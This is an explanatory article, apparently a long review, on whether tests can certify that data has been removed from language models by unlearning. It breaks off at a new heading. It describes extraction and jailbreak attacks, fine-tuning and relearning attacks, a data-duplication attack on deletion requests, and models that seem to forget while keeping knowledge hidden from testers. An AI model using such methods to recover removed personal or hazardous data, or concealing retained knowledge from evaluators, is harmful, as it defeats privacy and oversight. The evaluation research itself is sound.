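# Can tests certify that data has been removed from an AI model?

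## What machine unlearning is and how it is tested

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model without retraining the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces most of the early work to a privacy law, the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which legislators wrote with ordinary stored records in mind. Researchers have since used the same techniques on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on material that isn't personal data, such as novels and hazardous biology. To check whether a technique has worked, testers mostly try to get the model to produce the material and count how often it does.

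### How training leaves a trace

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which it uses to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, a program feeds the model a passage, checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The next passage adjusts the same weights again. By the end of training, each document has slightly influenced billions of weights, none of which was shaped by that document alone.

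Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual shape of an argument. Sometimes it learns the text itself, which researchers call memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 tries (0.9 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.5%). Their threshold for memorization, one in a thousand, is therefore far above what general fluency would produce. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the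 Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract nearly the whole book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted book text from commercial models too.

If the developer now deletes its copy of the book, the weights stay the same, and the model does not consult the file when it answers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where a record has a known place and an administrator can erase it. Nobody can point to the weights that hold a given training example. The developer can train a new model from scratch without the book, which discards all the earlier computation. Or it can keep the old model and make the book harder to extract, either by filtering the output or by training the model further to steer it away from the text.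 This second approach is called suppression, and it may leave the information in the weights.

### Reasons for removal, and the evidence each one needs

People who ask a company to erase their personal data often object to the data being used, regardless of what the model outputs. The relevant evidence then concerns whether the record still influences the weights. Bogen and colleagues note that if the complaint is missing consent, retraining without the record may be enough, even if the model can still infer something about the person from other people's data. A filter might not address the complaint. Liu expects that withdrawing data in this sense may require a proof of unlearning, which is not always possible.

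Whether Article 17 applies to trained models is still disputed. European regulators have set a practical standard for a related question, when a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be "insignificant", given "all the means reasonably likely to be used". A company's evidence may include the model's resistance to state-of-the-art attacks, so attack tests are already relevant to the legal argument.

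Copyright holders can object to the model itself or to its outputs. A model that has memorized a book may be an infringing copy, and Cooper and colleagues note that this could matter in law even if nobody has a practical way to extract the text. For outputs, American courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original, which no formula can settle. Retraining a model without the original does not guarantee that its outputs won't be similar to it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those images were personal photographs in which the character appears. Evidence for a copyright claim therefore has to cover what the model produces and how often, since a passage that takes thousands of prompts to extract is a smaller practical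 risk than one that takes two.

With hazardous knowledge, the origin of the data hardly matters. The aim is to stop users from getting help with a weapon, and a model that never saw a list of dangerous papers could still fail if it can assemble the answer from harmless chemistry. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that much of this knowledge is dual-use, so removing it can also damage medicine or security work. Liu is more relaxed about proof in this case, arguing that people happily deploy models they deem "sufficiently safe". That is a fair description of practice, but it relies entirely on the tests, even though an opponent will be looking for exactly what the testers missed.

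### What counts as success, and three families of method

Researchers usually divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set is the data the model is supposed to lose, though the term is sometimes used loosely for facts. The retain set is the rest of the data, whose effect the model should keep. A removal procedure turns the original model into the unlearned model. The natural comparison is with the retrained model, which a developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone.

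Training is partly random, so retraining twice gives two different models. A careful comparison therefore compares many unlearned models with many retrained ones. Liu describes a 2023 competition that did this with a small image model and a dataset of faces. Entrants had to produce 512 unlearned models to match 512 retrained ones that the organisers kept secret. On the organisers' scale, the retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and a simple baseline about 0.06.

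Even a single retraining of a large language model is too expensive to run as a test. TOFU, a benchmark described in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), avoids this expense. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on questions and answers about fictional authors, then compare the result of unlearning with a model that never saw the forget set. Because the facts are invented, the model cannot have learned them in its original pretraining. When a request concerns real knowledge, however, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact may come from training records nobody has identified, in which case it is unclear even what the retrained model should leave out.

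**Exact unlearning** gives the same result as retraining, by construction. The usual example is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into, say, ten separate shards, trains a small model on each and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. If a deletion request affects one shard, the developer retrains only that shard's model. The other nine never trained on the deleted data, so no further argument is needed. As Liu puts it, "The algorithm is the proof". However, each small model learns from only a tenth of the data, and the developer has to plan for deletion before training starts. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that exact methods therefore typically do not apply to pretrained foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build on.

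**Certified unlearning** approximates retraining, with a proof of how close the result is. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, measure the gap, and smaller values mean the unlearned and retrained models are harder to tell apart. In one version, the developer continues training on the retain set only, caps the size of each update and adds random noise to it. As these steps accumulate, the model depends less on whether its starting point had learned from the forget set, and the proof puts a limit on the remaining difference.

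**Heuristic unlearning** comes with no proof. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training moves the weights θ so as to lower a loss L, which is small when the model gives the correct tokens high probability. Gradient ascent flips the sign for the loss on the forget set, L_f:

$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L \qquad\qquad \text{gradient ascent: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_f$$

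Here ∇ marks the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Because the model uses the same weights for everything else, the procedure can ruin its general ability to write. Two refinements are common in the literature. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a form of gradient ascent in which an example's effect on the weights shrinks as the model becomes less likely to reproduce it. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) drives the model's internal signals towards a fixed random pattern when the input comes from the forget set, and holds them steady on the retain set.

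Most unlearning methods are heuristic. Of the 132 unlearning papers that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) classified in *SoK*, a systematic review, 98 have no certificate, 25 have one and 9 are exact. Of the 25 certified papers, 14 assume a convex loss (roughly, an error surface with a single valley), which modern neural networks do not have. The review favoured methods that scale to large models, so the proportions partly reflect its selection. Even so, Zhang, Xia and colleagues state that most techniques for large language models come without guarantees.

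### The main kinds of test

The simplest test is to ask the model about what it was meant to forget. For hazardous knowledge, testers often compare scores before and after unlearning on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber-security topics. But a model can easily appear to have forgotten something when it is tested only with direct questions. *ShadowBench* (2026) applied the unlearning method NPO to Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On questions that named the target, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.31 to 0.11, but accuracy on the benchmark's tests of related associations was still 65%, down from 100%. In a Llama model, NPO lowered accuracy on those tests to 35%, but accuracy on a sanity check also fell from 100% to 36.5%, so the model had lost much more than the target.

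Testers can use adversarial prompts to seek the same information indirectly. They might ask the model to play a role, or start a sentence that only the missing fact would complete. This is the most common form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

Membership inference is a narrower test of whether a given item was in the training data. The tester typically looks for signs that the model is unusually confident about the item. A positive result suggests that a trace of the item remains, but does not show that anyone could reconstruct the content from it.

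Testers can also inspect activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They commonly train a small classifier, called a probe, to see whether it can recover the removed fact from the activations even when the model's answer leaves it out.

In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model further, perhaps on a few items from the forget set, and checks whether it recovers its knowledge of the others. Zhang and colleagues argue for tests of this kind because a model can perform badly on the forget set even when a few small weight changes would make it perform well. Any model learns something from extra training, so the tester also needs to give a retrained model the same extra training as a control.

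### Access, threat models and success rates

These tests need different kinds of access. Anyone who can message a chatbot can try direct questions and adversarial prompts, and some membership tests need only the output probabilities. Reading activations requires the weights, and relearning requires either the weights or a developer's service that lets customers fine-tune the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can try all of these attacks.

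A threat model states what an attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. In *REBEL* (2026), for example, the attacker can query the unlearned model but cannot see its weights or gradients. A model that resists this attacker may still fail against one who has the weights and a few hours of computing time.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that recover removed material under stated conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses a second language model to write the attacks and a judge to score each response for leakage. Any score above 0.2 counts as a success, and failed prompts are rewritten and tried again. A stricter threshold would give a lower rate from the same responses, and allowing more retries could give a higher one. A rate of zero, which researchers call a null result, depends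 on the same choices.

Almost all the unlearning methods that developers can run on large language models today are heuristic, so the evidence that they worked consists of failed attacks, and testers can always try another attack. Besides the tests above, Xu and colleagues report that forgotten data has been recovered through repeated sampling and through quantization, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision. They conclude that passing a test is evidence of removal only for the routes, conditions and times tested. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, likewise hold that such tests cannot ensure that forgotten data is unrecoverable. Regulators, authors and the people whom the data describes nevertheless want to be told that it is gone. Can any number of failed attacks justify telling them so, and if not, what could?

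## What it means for data to be gone from a model

Researchers use at least four standards for deciding whether data is gone from a model. The first requires the unlearning procedure to give exactly the same results as retraining without the data, and the second requires nearly the same results. The third requires that the weights carry no information about a particular answer, and the fourth requires that nobody with a stated level of access can extract that answer. A model can meet one of these standards and plainly fail another, so a claim of removal is hard to assess until the developer names the standard.

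### Equivalence to retraining

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as an equality between two probability distributions. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and D∖F for the retain set. The models that unlearning produces must have the same distribution as the models that retraining on D∖F produces:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathsf{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathsf{Train}(D \setminus F)\big)$$

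Here Θ_D is the original model and 𝓛 is the distribution of the resulting weights. The equality has to hold for every dataset and every forget set. It is a property of the procedure, so one unlearned model doesn't settle whether the procedure matches retraining, just as one throw doesn't settle whether a die is fair.

Exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, so most work uses an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions must stay below a chosen limit. Certified unlearning usually expresses that distance with epsilon and delta, but Yoon and colleagues accept other measures and allow comparisons of either weights or behaviour. If the weights are close in the epsilon-delta sense, any test that starts from the weights, including further training, must give similar results on unlearned and retrained models, but if only the answers to some set of prompts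 are close, the models could still differ a great deal internally. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that a procedure which sees only the trained model and the forget set sometimes cannot meet even the approximate standard, because different datasets can lead to the same model.

Both versions target only what the model would not have learned without the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with a memorization score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right when it trained on that example, minus the probability when it did not. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair". A model that trained on the photograph may reproduce that label, in which case the score is close to 1, because a model that didn't train on it would almost never do so. For an ordinary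 photograph of a cat labelled "cat", the score is close to 0, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the data.

If the forget set contains only examples with scores near 0, the developer can therefore come close to the result of retraining without changing the model. For this reason, Triantafillou and colleagues call the goal of matching a retrained model "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of matching a model that never trained on any example of the concept. Yoon and colleagues instead want to reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. The more ambitious goal is closer to what people want when they ask for dangerous knowledge to be removed, but it requires someone to identify every relevant example, which Triantafillou and colleagues concede may be impossible in practice.

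### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider removing the answer to a question rather than a set of documents. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, the correct answer, or 1949. A developer could train and unlearn a model in the same way in a hypothetical world where the answer was 1949. If unlearning removed the information, the weights in the two worlds should not differ predictably. They may differ through the randomness of training, but nobody should be able to work out the year from them.

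Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely before a reader sees the weights, the uncertainty is one bit. Weights that always reveal the year have one bit of mutual information with it. Weights that let the reader pick the right year 90% of the time have about half a bit, and weights that let the reader do no better than chance have none.

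Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and a removal procedure shouldn't have to prevent that inference.

Unlike equivalence to retraining, this definition has the advantage that nobody has to find the documents that taught the model the fact. But it can also require removing information that retraining would leave in place. If the retain set includes an article about the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, a model trained from scratch on that set may well have the founding year in its weights. A developer could also meet this definition by overwriting every weight with random numbers, but that would remove everything else too, and the result would look nothing like a retrained model.

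Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a large model. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. If further training on some of the removed facts restores high accuracy on the others, the information must still have been in the model. If accuracy stays near chance, they conclude only that mutual information is "probably low". The model's ordinary answers are even weaker evidence. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates the information visible in a model's output from the information in its hidden states, the internal signals behind that output. It shows that changing the model's final stage, which turns those signals into words, can make the visible information very small while the information in the hidden states remains.

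### Resistance to extraction

The last standard is that no attacker with the access, knowledge and resources specified in a threat model can extract the data. Deeb and Roger distinguish between people who use the model normally and might stumble on the information, attackers who retrain the model on a limited budget, and attackers who don't know the information and try to extract it with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) or by manipulating the model's internal signals.

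The standard also needs a definition of success. An attacker who asks the model to choose between two founding years and gets the right one half the time has extracted nothing. An attack should count as successful if the attacker does better with the model than without it.

If a model's weights contain no information about an answer, no attacker who has only the weights can recover it. Equivalence to retraining gives no such protection. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate this with a sum. Suppose a company publishes its total salary bill, which is 500,000 before Alice deletes her record and 440,000 afterwards. The company would get the same new total by starting again without Alice's record, so the deletion is perfect by the retraining standard. But anyone who saw both totals can work out that Alice earned 60,000.

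Deletion can even expose someone else's data. Suppose three people earn 30,000, 40,000 and 90,000, and their company publishes the median, 40,000. If the highest earner withdraws and the company reports the lower of the two remaining values, it publishes 30,000, which is another person's salary. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a specially built task, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time. Their examples involve statistics, not chatbots. An attacker has little need for this method with an open-weight language model, because they may still have the old version on their disk.

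### Five hard cases

The table applies all four standards to the same cases to show how they differ. In the cases of the inferable fact, the second copy and the correct guess, the developer is assumed to have retrained from scratch. "Close to retraining" refers to the weights.

| Case | Same as retraining | Close to retraining | No information in weights | Nobody can extract it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
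| Retained data implies the fact | Gone | Gone | Not gone | Not gone if the attacker can combine the clues |
| A second copy is in the retain set | Gone | Gone | Not gone if the model learned from the copy | Not gone if prompts can bring it out |
| A filter blocks the answer | Not gone | Not gone | Not gone | Gone for users the filter stops; not gone for anyone with the weights |
| The model refuses but relearns at once | Not gone | Not gone | Not gone | Gone for users who only ask; not gone for anyone who can train it |
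| A retrained model guesses correctly | Gone | Gone | Gone if the guess is luck; a guessable fact is outside the definition | Gone if the attacker could guess as well without the model |

**Inferable facts.** A model may still be able to deduce a removed fact from the facts it retains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a made-up family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. Under the dataset's rules, those two facts imply the removed one. They define "deep unlearning" as removing enough facts that the target no longer follows from what remains. Here, the developer could also remove either the marriage or the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and both choices satisfy the definition equally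 well. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of deletions that would achieve deep unlearning. They tested four unlearning methods on four language models, and the methods either left the target deducible or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

The problem also occurs with claims about real companies. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the work on hidden states, describes a case in which unlearning made a model much less certain that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model remained more confident that Oxford owns a company called Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place.

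**Second copies.** *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turns this case into an attack. The attacker slips copies of some training data into the training set, then asks the developer to delete them. Even if the developer retrains from scratch without the copies, the originals are still in the training set, so the model behaves much as before. The attacker can then accuse an honest developer of ignoring the request. Removing duplicates first doesn't reliably prevent this, because Ye and colleagues also made near-copies that look different to a person but produce similar signals inside a model.

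Whether the remaining knowledge is a failure depends on the request. In ordinary datasets the same information often appears in several documents, and the benchmark *DUSK* (2025) is built on the principle that unlearning should remove only what is unique to the forget set. That is reasonable if one publisher has withdrawn permission and another with the same information has not. It is less suitable for someone who wants their home address removed, because the model may keep the address if it also appears in documents outside the forget set.

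**Filters and fast relearning.** A filter leaves the weights untouched, so only the threat model can justify a claim of removal. Fast relearning is harder to spot, because the weights have changed and direct questions no longer elicit the content. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal signals. The unlearned model scored 29.9% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing gives 25%. After further training on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Ideally, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes, a retrained model would not recover the removed content from such harmless training. If the retrained model does not recover it but the unlearned model does, the unlearned weights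 are not close to retrained ones.

A model can produce the right answer without having seen it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that knows how phone numbers work and may generate a particular number even after the developer has removed every document containing it. A test that counts any correct output as a leak would also fail a model retrained without the data. Such a test may still help measure exposure, but it can't show whether the developer removed the data.

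### Removing data and controlling outputs

The table's verdicts differ between standards about training data and standards about information. Bogen and colleagues centre their argument on a related distinction, between removing data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs. They argue that achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the other.

Suppression cannot replace removal because any information it leaves in the weights may still affect what the model produces. If a law requires the removal of a training example, a model that merely stops quoting it would probably not comply. Removal cannot replace suppression either, as the Mickey Mouse from CommonCanvas illustrates. Removing more data is a blunt remedy. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer who wants to remove Spiderman from an image generator could delete everything related to comic books, spiders,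 red and blue. That might work, but the model would also lose much that nobody wanted to remove. Retraining supplies a standard only after a person, not an algorithm, has decided what to leave out.

A user's prompt can also supply information that the model lacks. Suppose a model has never seen a patient's records but has trained on data about many similar people. If a user types in the patient's age, address and other details, the model may infer the patient's health status. Deleting the patient's own records would not prevent this, because the model never had them. Even a perfectly controlled output can be harmful if someone combines it with other information they already have.

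The two goals can conflict. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the developer may need to keep information in the filter that it has removed from the model. I think the hardest part of the argument to get around is that, for some requests, no version of the complete system can both lack information about the material and reliably withhold it.

Many methods meant to remove data seem to suppress it instead. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on gradient ascent. One compared a model's internal signals for forgotten questions, retained questions and similar questions it had never seen. A model that had lost the forgotten data should treat those questions like the unseen ones, but the forgotten questions formed a separate cluster, so the model could still tell them apart. When researchers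 put a forgotten question next to an ordinary one, the model often failed on the ordinary one too. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten material triggers bad answers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports similar evidence for image classifiers. For most of 12 unlearning methods, adjusting the model's internal features restored much of the removed information.

### Where suppression is enough

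Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be sufficient in commercial use if the model no longer reproduces the material under expected conditions, and that developers can even prefer it when it meets the practical need. Yoon and colleagues, who want the word "unlearning" used much more strictly, agree that preventing disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs.

European privacy law offers a precedent for suppressing data without deleting it. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what Google must do when a person asks it to remove links from searches for their name. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to suppress the results in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The measures had to prevent or "at the very least, seriously discourage" access. A chatbot that withholds somebody's address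 could plausibly meet a similar standard. Suppression also suits a copyright complaint about outputs alone, and a hosted service that wants to keep hazardous instructions from its users, provided that the tests cover people who try hard to get the instructions as well as ordinary users.

Suppression is poorly suited to complaints about the training itself. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on another model's mathematical reasoning without permission. The company could block every solution from that dataset and keep the improvement in mathematics, which was the reason for taking the data. Under the retraining standard, the model must lose that improvement too, unless the remaining data would have produced it. Suppression is also poorly suited to models with public weights, because the developer can't make anyone else run its filter.

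### Two meanings of "certify"

The word "certify" is similarly ambiguous. In certified unlearning, it refers to a proof that depends on assumptions about the training procedure. Outside mathematics, people usually certify something by gathering evidence that it meets a stated standard. A mechanic who certifies a car has done the required checks on a particular day, but has not proved that the brakes will never fail.

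Regulators tend to use the second meaning. The EDPB, for example, considers whether the likelihood of extraction is "insignificant", given the means reasonably likely to be used. Bogen and colleagues expect that courts and regulators would judge suppression by whether the developer made a reasonable or proportionate effort, using red-teaming as evidence of how difficult extraction is. A developer could meet these standards even if an unusual attack later succeeded.

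If certification means proof, tests can provide it only in trivial cases. For example, a tester can ask every question if the threat model allows only a thousand listed questions and the model always gives the same answer to each, but real attackers can write their own questions. Tests on one model also can't prove that a removal procedure is equivalent to retraining without the data, because that claim covers every dataset and every run. A mathematical proof can establish this equivalence, but it doesn't rule out a second copy of the data in the retain set or a removed fact that can be inferred from two others.

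If certification means showing that a model meets a stated standard, tests can provide it, though people may still dispute whether the standard is demanding enough. The certificate would have to name the information, the attackers, the tests and the acceptable rate of extraction. How much confidence it deserves depends on how strongly the failed attacks suggest that untried ones would fail too.

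## What a failed attack shows

When an attack on an unlearned model fails, the tester learns that one attack, run in one way, did not recover the material. A claim of removal also covers attacks that nobody has run. The argument that testing alone cannot establish such a claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that information is gone is to say that every attack the threat model allows would fail.
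2. An evaluation runs a finite number of attacks.
3. The failure of the attacks that testers tried does not rule out the success of one they did not try.
4. Therefore no evaluation, however large, entails that the information is gone.

"Entails" is a strict word here. Failed attacks might still make removal very likely, and how likely is partly a matter of statistics.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is close to a definition under the extraction standard, and it also follows from the no-information standard for attackers who have only the weights. A successful attack does not by itself refute a claim of equivalence to retraining, because a retrained model may leak too. But that claim is just as broad, because it covers every possible comparison with retrained models, and testers can make only some of them.

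The second premise is hard to dispute when prompts are free text. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive about 10^90 different 20-token prompts, which is more than the number of particles in the known universe. Testing a removal method, rather than a single model, also means covering the possible forget sets. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the number of these sets grows exponentially with the size of the training data. A dataset of 100 records has about 10^30 of them.

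The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. A successful attack shows that the model can produce the material, but an attack may fail just because it is a poor one. *SMI* (2026) uses "illusory forgetting" for the mistake of reading a failed attack as successful unlearning. Training a model to resist attacks, for example, lowers the attack success rate without removing anything. Deeb and Roger make the same point about jailbreaks: "even if some attacks fail, others may succeed". Later attacks have refuted several published claims of removal.

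### Choosing a smaller threat model

The argument does not apply if the developer chooses a threat model small enough to test completely, such as a fixed menu of questions with fixed answers. The resulting certificate is sound, but the developer would need new evidence to certify the same model online with a text box where users can type anything.

Most limits that companies place on users do not shrink the problem this much. If a service allows each user 100 messages, an attacker can send only 100 prompts but can choose them from all possible prompts, so a tester who wants to rule out success has to consider all of them. Narrowing the threat model rarely makes a claim small enough to check case by case, though it is a legitimate way to make the claim more modest. A hosted chatbot, for example, does not need a certificate against people who can edit its weights.

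### One strong test in place of many

A more promising reply is that testers don't need to try everything if one test is at least as strong as all the others. Engineers design buildings to carry several times their intended load. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. If nobody can recover the knowledge even by fine-tuning the model, perhaps nobody can recover it with a prompt.

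Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, made with eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. Each version faced five prompt attacks and six attacks that altered the model's weights or internal signals. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran an attack hidden from the people defending the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. Different attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, so a failed attack gives some information about untried ones.

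A prompt attack can score higher than the particular fine-tuning attack a tester runs. Feng and colleagues describe fine-tuning attacks as an upper bound, roughly because anyone who can change the weights can also leave them alone and type a prompt, so that person's best available attack must be at least as good as the best prompt attack. They also warn that such strong tests can add information of their own. But the tester's fine-tuning attack may not be the best one, and it isn't guaranteed to beat every prompt. On the original Llama model, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt attack scored 75% on the biology questions and the best tampering attack scored 71%.

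A certificate depends on the fine-tuning attack failing, which rarely happened in this experiment. Che and colleagues picked the best version from each of the eight methods. After tampering, seven of them scored between 57% and 71%, compared with 70% for the original model before any attack. Only TAR held the score down, to 36%, and its model struggled to write fluent text. The evidence for the ceiling therefore comes mostly from models that had plainly kept the knowledge. We can infer little from it about a fluent model that resists fine-tuning, which is the model a developer would want to certify.

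Deeb and Roger identify one way such a model could still mislead a tester. If the unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on some of the facts might not bring back the others. Their relearning test works well on current methods, but it could miss information hidden this way. A strong test can make the third premise matter less in practice without making it false.

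### Zero leaks in 520 tries

Suppose a tester draws 520 prompts at random from a fixed pool, sends each one once and sees no leak. If a fraction p of such trials leaks, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^520. The tester can't show that p is zero but can work out how large p would have to be for a clean result to be surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5%, and writing n for the number of trials:

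$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 520 trials this gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends it but warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

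The calculation also requires independent trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that testers often write many prompts from one template, so if one fails, the others are likely to fail too. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each, they would provide roughly as much information as 153 independent prompts. By the same reasoning, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. The bound also rises, from 0.57% to about 1.1%, if the judge that scores the answers misses half of all leaks.

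### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound does not tell a regulator how much more confident to be after the test than before it. Kaur addresses this by comparing two hypotheses, one in which the model fails at some rate p and one in which it fails at half that rate. Kaur's subject is harmful answers in general, but the arithmetic is the same for leaks. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

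$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

A value of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a value near 0 means it is strong evidence for the lower rate. The table applies the formula to a tester who initially considers the two rates equally likely.

| Rates compared | Effect of 520 clean trials on the odds | Probability of the higher rate afterwards | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
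|---|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | × 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | × 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | × 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

The same 520 trials are good evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that one result can move the odds on a given budget. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A laboratory can do this arithmetic before running a test to find out what the result will entitle it to claim. Kaur argues against critics who come close to saying that benchmarks are useless.

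Evidence that leaks are rare is not evidence that the information is gone. In 520 trials, a tester should expect about five leaks if the leak rate is 1%, and between two and three if it is 0.5%. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven. But if the answer is practically impossible to guess and the leak is reproducible, that one leak also refutes the claim that nobody can extract the information.

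### Telling a leaky model from a clean one

It is tempting to judge a test by how often its attacks succeed. Kaur shows why this is the wrong measure. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds against a leaky model and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against a clean one. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is leaky change by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

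If an attack works on 90% of leaky models and seems to work on 10% of clean ones, one failure divides the odds of a leak by nine. If it also seems to work on 85% of clean models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third, and at 90% for both, a failure changes nothing. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, not measurements. In unlearning, an attack can seem to work on a clean model because the tester counts lucky guesses, or facts that follow from the retain set, as leaks. Attacks too weak to extract anything from any model are probably a more common problem. Their success rate is zero on both leaky and clean models, so their failure is also no evidence.

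To estimate q₁, testers need a model known to contain the information. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating q₀ requires a model that never had the information. Deeb and Roger did something close to this with randomly generated birthdays. They taught a model the birthdays and then trained it to hide them, which lowered its accuracy to 35%. The relearning test raised it to 83%. On a model that had never learned the birthdays, the same test reached at most 31%. A gap this wide gives testers good reason to take a failed attack seriously, at least for models that hide facts in a similar way.

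Other tests separate the two cases poorly. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* describes an experiment with 502 models on two datasets, in which retraining without a chosen record guaranteed its deletion. The researchers checked whether a membership inference test could tell models with the record from models without it. The test succeeded for some records, succeeded for others only when given a richer set of the models' internal signals, and never succeeded for a third group. For records in that third group, a tester using this method would get much the same reading whether or not the developer had deleted the record.

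### When the attacker chooses the prompts

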